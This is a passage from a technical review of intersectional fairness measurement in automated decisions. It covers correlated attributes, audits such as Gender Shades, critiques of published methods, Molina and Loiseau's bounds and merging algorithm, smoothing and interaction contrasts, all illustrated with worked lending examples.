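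Lee and colleagues use the weights because a group with one member can't be spread across several clusters, so without weights it would produce a large disparity in any clustering. They keep the weights but add separate terms for the single-attribute groups, and take the maximum of all the terms. They also allow terms for groups defined by two or more attributes.

One test used data about 1,994 US communities, described by 18 two-valued attributes derived from racial demographics. Only 1,180 of the 262,144 possible combinations occurred. Adding terms for single attributes and pairs substantially reduced disparities in the larger groups they define, but slightly worsened scores for the fully specified combinations. An evaluator who uses a size-weighted measure across combined groups should therefore keep the separate scores as well.

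Another solution is to score every group defined by any subset of the attributes. This scores women as a whole directly, so the guarantee no longer depends on the averaging argument.

### Gaps caused by correlated attributes

When sex and race are correlated, a lender that ignores sex can still show a sex gap, as in the earlier comparison with the super-attribute. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, whatever their sex. If 75% of the men but only 25% of the women are white, the sex gap is the race gap multiplied by the difference in racial mix, or 0.20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10. Adding the race and sex gaps gives 0.30, although no two combined groups differ by more than 0.20.

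Correlation can also hide a real disadvantage. Suppose a second lender approves 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 40% of Black men and 30% of Black women. Women do worse by 0.10 within each race, and sex and race don't interact. If 25% of the men and 75% of the women are white, then

men: 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.45

women: 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.45.

Separate scoring gives a sex gap of zero, despite a disadvantage that affects every woman, because more of the women than of the men belong to the favoured race. It also understates the race gap, at 0.15 instead of 0.20. If the correlation between sex and race were slightly stronger, women would appear to do better than men.

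An evaluator with the combined rates can divide the sex gap into two parts. Let $p_r$ and $q_r$ be the shares of men and women who belong to race $r$, and let $m_r$ and $f_r$ be their approval rates. The difference between the overall rates of men, $M$, and women, $W$, is

$$M - W = \sum_r \frac{p_r + q_r}{2}(m_r - f_r) + \sum_r (p_r - q_r)\frac{m_r + f_r}{2}.$$

The first sum measures differences between men and women of the same race, and the second measures the effect of men and women having different racial mixes. For the first lender the two parts are 0 and 0.10, and for the second they are 0.10 and −0.10. The separate scores alone are not enough to calculate these parts.

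A sex gap due to the racial mix still matters, because women at the first lender get fewer loans and the lender's treatment of Black applicants affects women more than men. But the gap doesn't mean that the lender would have decided differently for a man of the same race. An evaluator who reported sex and race as two separate problems would lead the developer to look for a separate cause of the sex gap that doesn't exist.

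### Missed disparities in real data

The best-known empirical case is *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial systems that classified the gender of faces in photographs. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. As Filippi and colleagues recount, all three did better on men and on people with lighter skin, but performance fell sharply for darker-skinned women. The error rate for that group reached 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

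The audit shows that separate scores can understate a problem even when they detect it. Scoring by sex and by skin type would have revealed disparities on both attributes, but averaging darker-skinned women with better-served groups would have made those disparities look less severe. The audit is now mainly of historical interest because it tested products on the market nearly a decade ago.

In *Intersectional Divergence*, Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) compared a separate score with the results inside each combined group, using models that predict a number instead of making a yes-or-no decision. They trained XGBoost, a common method that combines many decision trees, on 80% of each of three datasets and tested it on the rest. The models predicted law students' undergraduate grades (LSAC), people's incomes in a US labour survey (NLSY79) and criminal defendants' risk scores (COMPAS).

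For each dataset, they calculated the average size of the model's error for white people and for others. In the income data, they instead compared people who were neither Black nor Hispanic with people who were either. The table shows how much larger the first group's error was than the second's. A negative figure means it was smaller.

| Dataset | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades | −14.1% | −16.3% | −12.8% |
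| Income | 26.8% | 48.6% | −3.3% |
| Risk scores | 1.0% | −1.4% | 13.9% |

For grades, the overall racial difference describes both sexes reasonably well. For income, nearly all of the racial difference is among men. For risk scores, scoring race alone shows a difference close to zero, but among women the error is 13.9% larger for white defendants.

Scoring both race and sex separately would have done somewhat better. Using the group sizes in the whole COMPAS dataset as weights, the average error is about 0.293 for men and 0.266 for women, a sex gap of about 0.026, compared with a race gap of 0.003. The largest difference between combined groups is 0.042, between non-white men and non-white women. The separate scores would therefore have shown a disparity, but they would have understated its size and made sex alone appear responsible.

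The figures also have weaknesses as evidence of unfair treatment. Average absolute error counts a risk score that is too high the same as one that is too low, although only the first harms the defendant. In the income data, the largest errors are for men who are neither Black nor Hispanic, and groups with higher incomes tend to have larger errors in dollars. The risk-score result for women depends on small samples. The dataset has 1,100 women in one racial group and 759 in the other, so a 20% test set would contain only about 220 and 150. Germino and colleagues give no intervals for this comparison.

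Another of their results comes closer to fairness gerrymandering. In the income data, the model predicted incomes above $150,000 for some men who were neither Black nor Hispanic and for some Black or Hispanic women. It never did so for Black or Hispanic men, or for women who were neither, although some people in both groups had incomes that high. An auditor who checked each attribute separately would have found such predictions for men, for women, for Black or Hispanic people and for everyone else, and would have missed that two of the four combined groups had none. High predictions are rare, so a few people could account for this result, but it shows that the crossing pattern in Model 2 can appear without anyone designing it.

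### Training a model to meet separate targets

The risk of missing a disparity grows when developers use the separate scores to train or repair the model. Suppose the first lender in the section on correlation closes its sex gap by raising every woman's chance of approval by 0.10. The approval rates become 0.70 for white women, 0.60 for white men, 0.50 for Black women and 0.40 for Black men. Men and women now both have an overall rate of 0.55, and the race gap falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Both separate scores have improved, but the intersectional gap has risen from 0.20 to 0.30 because white women's rate rose while Black men's stayed the same. Giving white and Black applicants the same rate would have closed every gap.

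Improving fairness for one attribute can also reduce it for another that the developer didn't consider. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2024), Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested eleven methods for improving fairness. In 57.5% of cases on average, and in up to 88.3%, improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for another that the method didn't target. Separate scoring would detect this harm if the evaluator scored every attribute again after each change.

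Evidence on whether separate targets make combined groups worse off is harder to interpret. Germino and colleagues ranked 13 models over 80 trials, 20 random splits of each of four datasets. One measure compared the distributions of predictions between groups for each attribute, then averaged across attributes. Another, their own, compared squared errors between combined groups, giving more weight to the outcomes that matter most. A method by Pérez-Suay and colleagues, paired with a simple nearest-neighbour model, had the best average rank on the first measure, 2.4, and the worst on the second, 10.7.

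This result doesn't clearly show a conflict between separate and combined fairness, because the two measures differ in more than their groups. The first ignores true outcomes, while the second depends on prediction errors. This model also had the worst average rank for overall squared error, so its poor result may simply reflect poor predictions. A clean test would use the same rate for both kinds of group and compare models of similar accuracy.

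A model can also close a gap in errors by becoming less accurate for the best-served group, which helps nobody. Germino and colleagues' training method avoids rewarding this by leaving that group out of the fairness penalty.

*APFEx* compares separate and combined training targets more directly and reports what it calls perfect fairness. In training, it balances accuracy against a fairness penalty that covers either each attribute separately or all combined groups together. With the combined penalty, the gaps in positive-prediction and true-positive rates were both 0.0000 on four of five datasets, with no variation across ten runs.

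A model that gives everyone the same prediction would produce exactly these gaps, and the accuracies strongly suggest that this is what happened:

| Dataset | Accuracy without a fairness penalty | Combined penalty, one rate | Combined penalty, both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.6512 | 0.4578 | 0.5422 |
| Heart disease | 0.8219 | 0.4243 | 0.5757 |
| German credit | 0.7724 | 0.6850 | 0.6850 |
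| Adult | 0.8330 | 0.7603 | 0.7611 |

The middle column gives the accuracy for both penalties, the one on positive-prediction rates and the one on true-positive rates, because the two had the same accuracy. On COMPAS, 0.4578 and 0.5422 add up to 1, as do 0.4243 and 0.5757 on the heart-disease data. The standard deviations also match within each pair. This would happen if one model predicted "yes" for everyone and the other predicted "no", because each would be right where the other was wrong. On Adult, about 76% of people earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would give the accuracy in the table. The overall share of positive predictions would show whether the models gave everyone the same prediction, but the results tables don't include it.

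The comparison with separate targets therefore means little on these datasets. On the heart-disease data, training with separate penalties gave an accuracy of 0.7541 but a gap of 0.5355 in true-positive rates. *APFEx* treats this as evidence for penalising combined groups, but the model trained that way probably ignores its input, so it is not a useful alternative. The paper also uses the same label for per-attribute and intersectional gaps, so figures in neighbouring columns may measure different things.

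The fifth dataset, CelebA, gives a more credible result. The task was to predict whether a celebrity was smiling in a photograph, with gender and hair colour as the sensitive attributes. Training with the combined penalty on both rates gave an accuracy of 0.8490, close to the 0.8593 without a penalty, and a gap in positive-prediction rates of 0.0245. M-MAMO, an older method with separate penalties, had an accuracy of 0.8423 and a gap of 0.0344. If the two gaps can be compared, the combined penalty did only slightly better than separate ones.

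An evaluator can check for constant predictions by comparing the model's accuracy with that of always predicting the most common outcome, and by reporting the overall favourable-decision rate beside the gaps. An evaluator who finds a gap of exactly zero in every run should do both.

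## Estimating the intersectional gap from separate scores

Some evaluators have only separate scores, because nobody recorded sex and race in the same file. Others have one complete file but too few people in most combined groups. Both would benefit from a way to estimate the intersectional gap from the single-attribute rates.

Very different systems can produce those rates. Suppose an evaluator knows that Model 1 approves 60% of men, 45% of women, 62.5% of white applicants and 42.5% of Black applicants, and that the four combined groups are the same size. If the rate for white men is $x$, the rate is 1.25 − $x$ for white women, 1.20 − $x$ for Black men and $x$ − 0.35 for Black women. Any $x$ from 0.35 to 1 fits. Model 1's real rates have $x$ = 0.70, which gives an intersectional gap of 0.35. If $x$ were 0.35, the lender would approve 90% of white women and no Black women, and the gap would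 be 0.90. The evaluator has to add an assumption to produce a single estimate.

In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Mathieu Molina and Patrick Loiseau first assume that the sensitive attributes are independent, then examine what happens when they are not.

### Measuring unfairness by ratios

Molina and Loiseau compare groups by the logarithm of a ratio. For a decision $d$, such as approval or refusal, the unfairness on attribute $k$ is

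$$u_k(d) = \ln\frac{\max_{a_k} P(D=d \mid a_k)}{\min_{a_k} P(D=d \mid a_k)},$$

where $a_k$ runs over the values of that attribute. The *intersectional unfairness* $u^*$ is the same quantity for combined groups, taking whichever decision gives the larger result:

$$u^* = \max_d \ln\frac{\max_a P(D=d \mid a)}{\min_a P(D=d \mid a)}.$$

For a single dataset, $u^*$ equals the $\varepsilon$ of differential fairness. A value of ln 2, about 0.69, means that one group receives some decision twice as often as another.

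Molina and Loiseau prefer ratios to differences partly because, with many attributes, the largest difference between combined groups is close to 1 for most systems, which makes systems hard to compare. Their main result also relies on logarithms turning products into sums.

### When the sum is exact

The intersectional unfairness follows exactly from the separate scores if the attributes are independent of one another both in the whole population and among people who receive the same decision. In that case,

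$$u^* = \max_d \sum_k u_k(d).$$

The evaluator adds up the attributes' terms for approvals, does the same for refusals, and takes the larger sum. Adding each attribute's largest term regardless of the decision can give a figure that is too high, because one attribute's term may come from approvals and another's from refusals.

The proof has four steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, $P(d \mid a) = P(d)\,P(a \mid d)/P(a)$.
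2. Independence splits both $P(a \mid d)$ and $P(a)$ into one factor per attribute. Applying Bayes' rule to each attribute then gives $P(d \mid a) = P(d)\prod_k P(d \mid a_k)/P(d)$.
3. Each factor depends on only one attribute. The combined group with the highest rate is therefore the one with the highest-rate value of every attribute, and the group with the lowest rate has the lowest-rate value of every attribute.
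4. Dividing the highest rate by the lowest cancels every $P(d)$, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

Independence in the population is not enough on its own, because it only lets us split $P(a)$ in the second step. Molina and Loiseau give a counterexample with four combined groups of equal size, so the two attributes are independent. The system approves 75% of two groups and 25% of the other two, in the same crossing pattern as Model 2. Every single-attribute rate is 50%, so every term is zero, but the true unfairness is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Each favoured group makes up 3/8 of approved people, but would make up 1/4 if the attributes were independent among them. A model can create this dependence without being given the attributes, because its other inputs may carry information about several of them at once.

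### How narrow the conditions are

Molina and Loiseau say that real data will almost never meet both conditions. For yes-or-no decisions, the conditions are so narrow that the sum is never needed.

Let women make up a share $w_1$ of approved applicants and $w_0$ of refused applicants, let $b_1$ and $b_0$ be the corresponding shares for Black applicants, and let $r$ be the overall approval rate. If sex and race are independent among people who receive the same decision, Black women make up $w_1b_1$ of those approved and $w_0b_0$ of those refused. For sex and race to be independent among all applicants as well,

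$$r w_1b_1 + (1-r)w_0b_0 = \big(r w_1 + (1-r)w_0\big)\big(r b_1 + (1-r)b_0\big).$$

This simplifies to

$$r(1-r)(w_1-w_0)(b_1-b_0) = 0.$$

So either women make up the same share of approved applicants as of refused applicants, and there is no sex gap, or Black applicants do, and there is no race gap. Becker, Geiger and Meek (2013), in *Perfect Tree-like Markovian Distributions*, call the general property *weak transitivity*. It holds for every pair of attributes, so a yes-or-no system that meets both conditions has a gap on at most one attribute. The sum then has at most one nonzero term, so it equals the maximum. With three possible decisions, such as approving, refusing and referring to a human, several attributes can have gaps.

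The result is more useful when the evaluator cares about only one decision. For approvals alone, the proof requires the sensitive attributes to be independent among all applicants and among those approved, but not among those refused. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white men, 60% of white women, 40% of Black men and 30% of Black women, and the groups are the same size. Within each race, women's approval rate is three quarters of men's, so the condition holds. For approvals, the terms are ln(0.70/0.35) = 0.693 for race and ln(0.60/0.45) = 0.288 for sex. Their sum, 0.981, equals the true value, ln(0.80/0.30). For refusals, the sum is 1.092, while the true value is ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.253.

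The same formulas work for the true-positive rate if the evaluator keeps only the applicants who would repay. The attributes then have to be independent among those applicants.

### The estimate in practice

An evaluator can calculate the sum whether or not the conditions hold, and Molina and Loiseau propose it as an approximation. For refusals under Model 1, the terms are ln(0.55/0.40) = 0.318 for sex and ln(0.575/0.375) = 0.427 for race. Their sum is 0.746, while the true value is ln(0.65/0.30) = 0.773. Converted to ratios, the estimate is that one combined group is refused 2.11 times as often as another, and the true figure is 2.17. The larger term alone would give 1.53.

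| | Largest single term | Sum for approvals | Sum for refusals | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.427 | 0.673 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.773 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Model 3 | 0.480 | 0.703 | 0.959 | 0.959 | 0.847 |

The estimate is slightly too low for Model 1, too high for Model 3 and completely wrong for Model 2, so it isn't a reliable upper or lower bound. Like the sum of plain gaps, it works best when the largest disparity is between white men and Black women, as in Models 1 and 3.

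The product in the proof also gives an estimated rate for each combined group. For Black women under Model 1, the estimated approval rate is 0.45 × 0.425/0.525 = 0.364, close to the real 0.35. The estimated refusal rate is 0.55 × 0.575/0.475 = 0.666. These two rates should add up to 1 but come to 1.03, which proves that the conditions don't hold. An evaluator can run this check without any combined data, but passing it doesn't prove that the conditions hold. Model 2 passes because both estimated rates are 0.50 for every group.

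The estimate can also point to the wrong groups when the attributes are correlated. Foulds and colleagues give an example of university admissions, adapted from medical data often used to illustrate Simpson's paradox:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 admitted (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 88% |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 72% |
| Overall | 78% | 83% | |

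Within each race, the university admits gender A at a higher rate. Overall it admits gender B at a higher rate, because most applicants of gender B belong to race 1, which has the higher admission rate. The largest terms, both from refusals, are 0.233 for gender and 0.867 for race. They add up to an estimate of 1.10, while the true value is 1.511. As ratios, these are 3.0 and 4.5. The estimate also implies that applicants of gender A and race 2 fare worst, but those of gender B and race 2 do.

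### A bound for most comparisons

To avoid assuming independence, Molina and Loiseau use a definition of fairness that covers most comparisons instead of all of them. Each comparison involves a decision drawn at random, in proportion to how often the system makes it, and two people drawn independently from those who received it. The *random unfairness* $U$ is the absolute log-ratio of the rates at which the two people's combined groups receive that decision. A system is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-*probably intersectionally fair* if $U$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in at most a share $\delta$ of comparisons. Under Model 2, 32% of comparisons involve groups whose rates differ by a factor of four, and the other 68% show no difference.

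Molina and Loiseau suggest that a system might count as fair to some extent if it discriminates against 1 person in 1,000, and that its operator might compensate that person directly. This is hard to accept when the people left out all belong to one small group. A group that makes up a share $p$ of the population appears in at most $2p$ of the comparisons, so with $\delta$ = 0.10 the guarantee can leave out any group of up to 5% of the population, however badly the system treats it. That violates the principle of minimal justice, which forbids a lower standard for some groups.

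Probable fairness avoids one flaw of the size-weighted measure by Kearns and colleagues. Molina and Loiseau imagine a population with one group of 1% and 990 groups of 0.1%. A system approves everyone in the larger group and half of each small group. It then changes how it treats the small groups, approving everyone in half of them and nobody in the other half. For 99% of people, the gap between their group's approval rate and the overall rate rises from 0.005 to about 0.50. The size-weighted measure stays at 0.005 because the larger group still determines it. A version of probable fairness that compares each group with the overall rate reflects the increase.

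The bound depends on how far the attributes are from independence. For a combined group $a$, let

$$L(a) = \ln\frac{P(a)}{\prod_k P(a_k)},$$

which compares the group's real share of the population with the share it would have if the attributes were independent. The average of $L$ over the population is the *total correlation*. It is zero only if the attributes are independent, and for two attributes it equals their mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If half of all applicants are women, and 75% of men but only 25% of women are white, the total correlation of sex and race is 0.131. The same calculation among people who received the same decision gives the conditional total correlation.

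The averages alone don't determine the bound. It uses the standard deviation $\sigma$ of $L$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_D$ of its conditional version. Every system is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-probably intersectionally fair with

$$\varepsilon = \max_d \sum_k u_k(d) + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,s}{\sqrt{\delta}}, \qquad s = \left(\sigma^{2/3} + \sigma_D^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The first part is the estimate from separate scores. The second is an allowance for dependence, which disappears when both independence conditions hold.

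With $\delta$ = 0.10, the bound is 1.03 for Model 1, where $s$ is only 0.031. The bound only has to hold for 90% of comparisons, yet it exceeds the largest disparity in any comparison, 0.773. The bound is 2.30 for Model 3 and 4.96 for Model 2. A bound of 4.96 means that the rates differ by at most a factor of about 143 in 90% of comparisons, but no two groups actually differ by more than a factor of four.

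The bound is this loose mainly because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, given only its standard deviation. The inequality must hold for every possible distribution, and in real distributions values far from the average are usually much rarer than it allows. The proof also assumes that the errors for the two people compared push the ratio in the same direction. Lowering $\delta$ to cover more comparisons makes the bound looser still. The allowance doubles when $\delta$ is cut to a quarter, and it grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero.

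Molina and Loiseau derived two further bounds. One replaces the highest combined rate with 1, which halves the allowance but adds other terms. The other uses Chernoff bounds, which account for the whole distribution, but it is harder to estimate and requires solving a hard optimisation problem. In their tests, both were usually tighter but still far from the exact values. They concede that their bounds "are not very effective" and value them mainly for explaining how separate and combined unfairness relate.

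An evaluator also can't calculate the allowance from separate scores. Both standard deviations depend on how often each combination of attributes occurs, overall and with each decision. If the attributes are in separate files, the evaluator has only the estimate, with no indication of its error.

When one file contains all the attributes, Molina and Loiseau argue that $s$ is easier to estimate than $u^*$, because its error depends on the total number of people instead of the number in each group. But their error formula treats the number of attribute combinations as fixed, and part of the error grows with the square of that number, so the advantage is smaller than it sounds. Sparse data also make independent attributes look dependent. With eight independent two-valued attributes and 2,000 people, the estimated total correlation would average about 0.06, although the true value is zero.

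### Merging attributes while the data allow

An evaluator with a complete file can improve on a sum of single-attribute terms by merging some of the attributes. If there are enough people to compare the four combinations of sex and race, but not enough to include age and disability as well, the evaluator can treat sex and race as one attribute. The sum then has three terms, one for sex and race together, one for age and one for disability, and it takes full account of any interaction between sex and race.

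Molina and Loiseau choose the merges with a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time without looking further ahead:

1. Start with every attribute separate.
2. List every way of merging two of the current attributes.
3. Discard any merge that would leave too few people with some combination of attribute values and decision. The basic version requires at least one person, and a stricter version requires more than a chosen threshold $\tau$.
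4. Among the remaining merges, choose the one that gives the smallest $s$.
5. Repeat from the second step until no merge is possible, and then add up the terms for the resulting attributes.

Suppose Model 2's lender also records two age groups, and age is unrelated to sex, race and the decisions. Merging sex with race reduces $s$ to 0, while merging either one with age leaves it at 0.55. The algorithm therefore merges sex with race, and the estimate rises from 0 to the correct value of 1.386.

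Molina and Loiseau don't search all possible groupings because the number grows very quickly. Eight attributes can be grouped in 4,140 ways, but the algorithm examines at most 84 candidates. It never undoes a merge, so an early choice can use up data that a better grouping would have needed. Merging never increases the total correlation but can increase $s$, though $s$ usually fell in their tests.

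As the file grows, the algorithm can merge more attributes, moving from separate scoring towards the super-attribute. Once it has merged them all, the sum has a single term, which is the measured intersectional unfairness. The estimate is therefore *consistent*, meaning that it converges to the true value as the amount of data increases. The plain sum of single-attribute terms is not consistent, since for Model 2 it would stay at zero with any number of applicants.

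We can't tell from consistency alone how much data is enough. If a combined group makes up 0.1% of applicants and the lender refuses a tenth of its members, only 1 applicant in 10,000 is a refused member of that group. With a threshold of 10, full merging would need more than 100,000 applicants.

The rule for discarding merges can also hide an extreme disparity. The lender from the start of this section approves 90% of white women and none of its 250 Black women. Because the file contains no approved Black women, the algorithm treats the combination as lacking data and does not merge sex with race. It returns 0.746, the same as for Model 1, although the true log-ratio is infinite. An evaluator who uses the algorithm should list every combination that blocked a merge, along with the group's size, because zero approvals are strong evidence of a disparity in a group of 250 but not in a group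 of two.

### Why smoothed estimates can ignore the data

An alternative is to estimate every combined group's rate directly, smoothing the estimates to handle empty or tiny groups. Smoothing adds $\alpha$ imaginary approvals and $\alpha$ imaginary refusals to each group. The result is also consistent, but when groups are small it depends mostly on $\alpha$.

Suppose 2,048 people apply for a loan and there are eight two-valued attributes, with 8 applicants in each of the 256 combined groups. The most extreme result possible is that the lender approves everyone in one group and nobody in another. For groups of size $n$, the smoothed log-ratio is then

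$$\ln\frac{n+\alpha}{\alpha} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{n}{\alpha}\right).$$

This is the highest value the estimate can take. It is 2.20 for $\alpha$ = 1 and 0.59 for $\alpha$ = 10, so with $\alpha$ = 10 the estimate could not reach Model 2's 1.386, whatever the lender did.

Chance also pushes the estimate close to this limit. If the lender decided every application by coin toss, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one group of eight applicants was all approved or all refused. The estimate would then be 2.08 or 2.20 with $\alpha$ = 1, and 0.53 or 0.59 with $\alpha$ = 10. The true value would be zero, so each of these figures reflects little more than the choice of $\alpha$.

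Groups with no members cause the opposite error. Smoothing gives them a rate of 0.5, which is almost never the highest or lowest. Molina and Loiseau warn that the estimate can be badly wrong if the worst-treated group is missing from the sample.

Foulds and colleagues compared smoothing with models that share information between groups. They scored each method on how well it predicted outcomes in held-out data, averaged over the combined groups. On the Adult data, smoothed counts did worse than all the other Bayesian models, and their difference from the best model, a neural network, grew from 0.007 to 0.026 when only a tenth of the training data was used. On COMPAS, which has fewer combined groups, smoothed counts did slightly better than two of the simpler models with the reduced training data. One of those was naive Bayes, which assumes that the attributes are independent among people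 with the same outcome. This is half of Molina and Loiseau's assumption, and naive Bayes would also miss the pattern in Model 2.

For small groups, the Bayesian test by Ferrara and colleagues has the advantage of showing how uncertain the result is.

### The experiments

Researchers need data where they know the true value to test an estimate of intersectional unfairness. Molina and Loiseau used records of 2,458,285 people from the 1990 US census. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether each person was poor, and weighted the data so that about half of the predictions were positive. The sensitive attributes included sex, being Hispanic, and not speaking English at home.

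Even 2.46 million records didn't contain every combination of all the attributes with both predictions, so Molina and Loiseau looked for sets of eight attributes for which every combination occurred. They found about 100 and selected 12 with varied levels of unfairness and dependence. They treated the value in the full file as the truth, then drew 20 samples of each size, from 100 to 2,000 people, and compared the estimates.

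The sum of single-attribute terms was reasonably close to the true unfairness on average. The bound, calculated for 90% of comparisons, was far above the exact value. The sum also converged much faster than the smoothed estimate as the samples grew. However, this first test measured how quickly each estimate approached its own long-run value, which for the sum can differ from the true unfairness, so even an estimate that always returned zero would have no error by this standard.

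The test of the greedy algorithm is more informative, because its estimate and the smoothed one both converge to the true value. With samples of 2,000, the smoothed estimates hardly changed between sets of attributes, although the true unfairness varied. They seemed accurate for some values of $\alpha$, but only because the true values happened to be close to the value the prior produced. The greedy estimate followed the true values better, though not perfectly, and gave reasonable results for all the thresholds tested. It was close to the smoothed estimate at a threshold of 1. A high threshold allowed few merges, so the estimate stayed close to the plain sum.

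The method would probably do worse in an ordinary audit than these results suggest. Molina and Loiseau required every combination to occur with both predictions, which excluded sets of attributes with very rare groups and sets in which the model never gave some group a favourable prediction. Twelve sets from one census, tested with one model, also can't show how often real systems have the crossing pattern that makes the sum fail.

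Their second test shows how badly the sum can underestimate unfairness. Molina and Loiseau generated 12 artificial populations with ten two-valued attributes and random probabilities for every combination of attributes and decision. Each single-attribute rate is an average over 512 combined groups, so the random differences nearly cancel out. They left the sum out of the plots for these populations because it was close to zero. If every set of probabilities were equally likely, the sum would be about 0.35 on average, while the true unfairness would usually exceed 6.9, which corresponds to a ratio of more than 1,000.

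Real systems are unlikely to treat 1,024 groups at random, so this is close to a worst case. It also shows that the sum was accurate on the census data because of how those data are structured. An evaluator who has only the separate scores can't check that structure.

Molina and Loiseau advise against their approximations when there is enough data to use the smoothed estimate directly, for example when each combined group has at least one person. One person is far too few for a reliable rate. An evaluator with a complete file would be safer measuring any combination with several hundred members directly, and using the merged estimate only for attributes that the data can't support together.

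## Testing for interaction and choosing which combinations to add

An evaluator who has every combined group's approval rate can measure interaction without assuming that the attributes are independent. For two attributes with two values each, this takes one line of arithmetic, but telling a real interaction from chance needs much more data than measuring a gap.

### The interaction contrast

The *interaction contrast* is the difference between two sex gaps, one among Black applicants and one among white applicants. With the earlier abbreviations for the four approval rates, it is

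$$(\text{BW} - \text{BM}) - (\text{WW} - \text{WM}) = \text{BW} - \text{BM} - \text{WW} + \text{WM}.$$

| | Women minus men, Black applicants | Women minus men, white applicants | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Model 2 | −0.60 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| Model 3 | −0.35 | −0.05 | −0.30 |

Comparing the race gap among women with the race gap among men gives the same results. The contrast can range from −2 to 2 because it subtracts one difference in rates from another.

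The contrast doesn't show which group the lender treats unusually. Given the other three rates in Model 3, Black women's rate without interaction would be 0.65 + 0.65 − 0.70 = 0.60, and their actual rate is 0.30 lower. The same calculation for white men gives 0.65 + 0.65 − 0.30 = 1.00, and their actual rate is also 0.30 lower. Black women can be identified as the exception only by looking at the four rates themselves, because their rate is 0.30 and the others are 0.65 or 0.70.

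An evaluator can also predict the combined rates from the *main effects*, which are the average effects of sex and of race. Model 3's overall approval rate is 0.575, and the rates for women and for Black applicants are each 0.10 lower. The main effects predict a rate of 0.575 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.375 for Black women. Their true rate is 0.30, so the prediction is too high by 0.075, a quarter of the contrast. The prediction for white men, 0.775, is too high by the same amount, so the predicted difference between white men and Black women, 0.40, is correct. This is why the sum of the two gaps matched that difference earlier.

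Evaluators who attribute part of Black women's disadvantage to interaction should therefore state the baseline they used. For Model 3, the interaction is 0.30 when measured against the other three groups' rates, but 0.075 when measured against the main effects.

### How the scale changes the answer

Model 1 has no interaction when the evaluator compares groups by the difference in their approval rates, but it does when the evaluator uses ratios. The direction of that interaction depends on whether the ratios compare approval rates or refusal rates.

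| Women compared with men, Model 1 | White applicants | Black applicants | Black women, relative to the separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in approval rates | −0.15 | −0.15 | As expected |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.79 | 0.70 | Worse |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 1.50 | 1.30 | Better |
| Ratio of approval odds | 0.52 | 0.54 | Almost as expected |

There can also be an interaction in differences but not in ratios. The lender in the previous section approved 80% of white men, 60% of white women, 40% of Black men and 30% of Black women. Women's approval rate is three quarters of men's in both races, so there is no interaction in ratios. The gap between men and women is 20 percentage points for white applicants and 10 for Black applicants, so the contrast in differences is 0.10.

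Some interactions don't depend on the choice of scale. Model 2 favours women among white applicants and men among Black applicants, and that reversal appears on every scale. In Model 3, Black women do worse than the separate effects predict on all four scales in the table.

Differences suit most audits because they can be converted into numbers of people. Model 3's contrast of −0.30 means 75 fewer loans among 250 Black women than expected from the other three groups' rates. The evaluator should choose a scale before seeing the results and use it for both gaps and interactions. Evaluators can easily break this rule by using logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, because it tests for interaction in odds.

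### Interaction and the super-attribute

Measuring the gap between combined groups doesn't reveal an interaction either. A lender that approves 35% of Black women and 70% of everyone else has an intersectional gap of 0.35 and a differential fairness $\varepsilon$ of 0.77, the same as Model 1. But its interaction contrast is −0.35, while Model 1's is zero. Any measure that uses only the highest and lowest rates will give these two lenders the same score.

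Measures that use every group also produce a single number. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a decision carries about the full combination of sensitive attributes. A score of zero means that the decision and the attributes are independent, but a higher score doesn't separate main effects from interaction.

Kanubala and Valera (2025) tested this problem experimentally in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*. They defined *multiple discrimination* as gaps on both attributes with a contrast of zero (as in Model 1), *intersectional discrimination* as a nonzero contrast with no gap on either attribute (as in Model 2), and *compounded discrimination* as gaps on both attributes with a nonzero contrast (as in Model 3).

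They then generated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions. Gender and race each had two equally likely values, and applicants also had education, income, savings, and a loan amount and duration. Three coefficients controlled how gender, race and their product affected the decision:

| Dataset | Gender | Race | Gender × race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
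| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Interaction only | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera scored the decisions with four metrics. Three were based on ratios between the lowest and highest group rates, between the rates of any two groups, and between a group's rate and the overall rate. The fourth was the size-weighted measure by Kearns and colleagues. All four were higher for the additive dataset than for the interaction-only dataset, and highest for the compounded one. Increasing either the additive effects or the interaction alone raised every metric. Kanubala and Valera concluded that the metrics respond more to additive harm than to interaction and can't distinguish the two.

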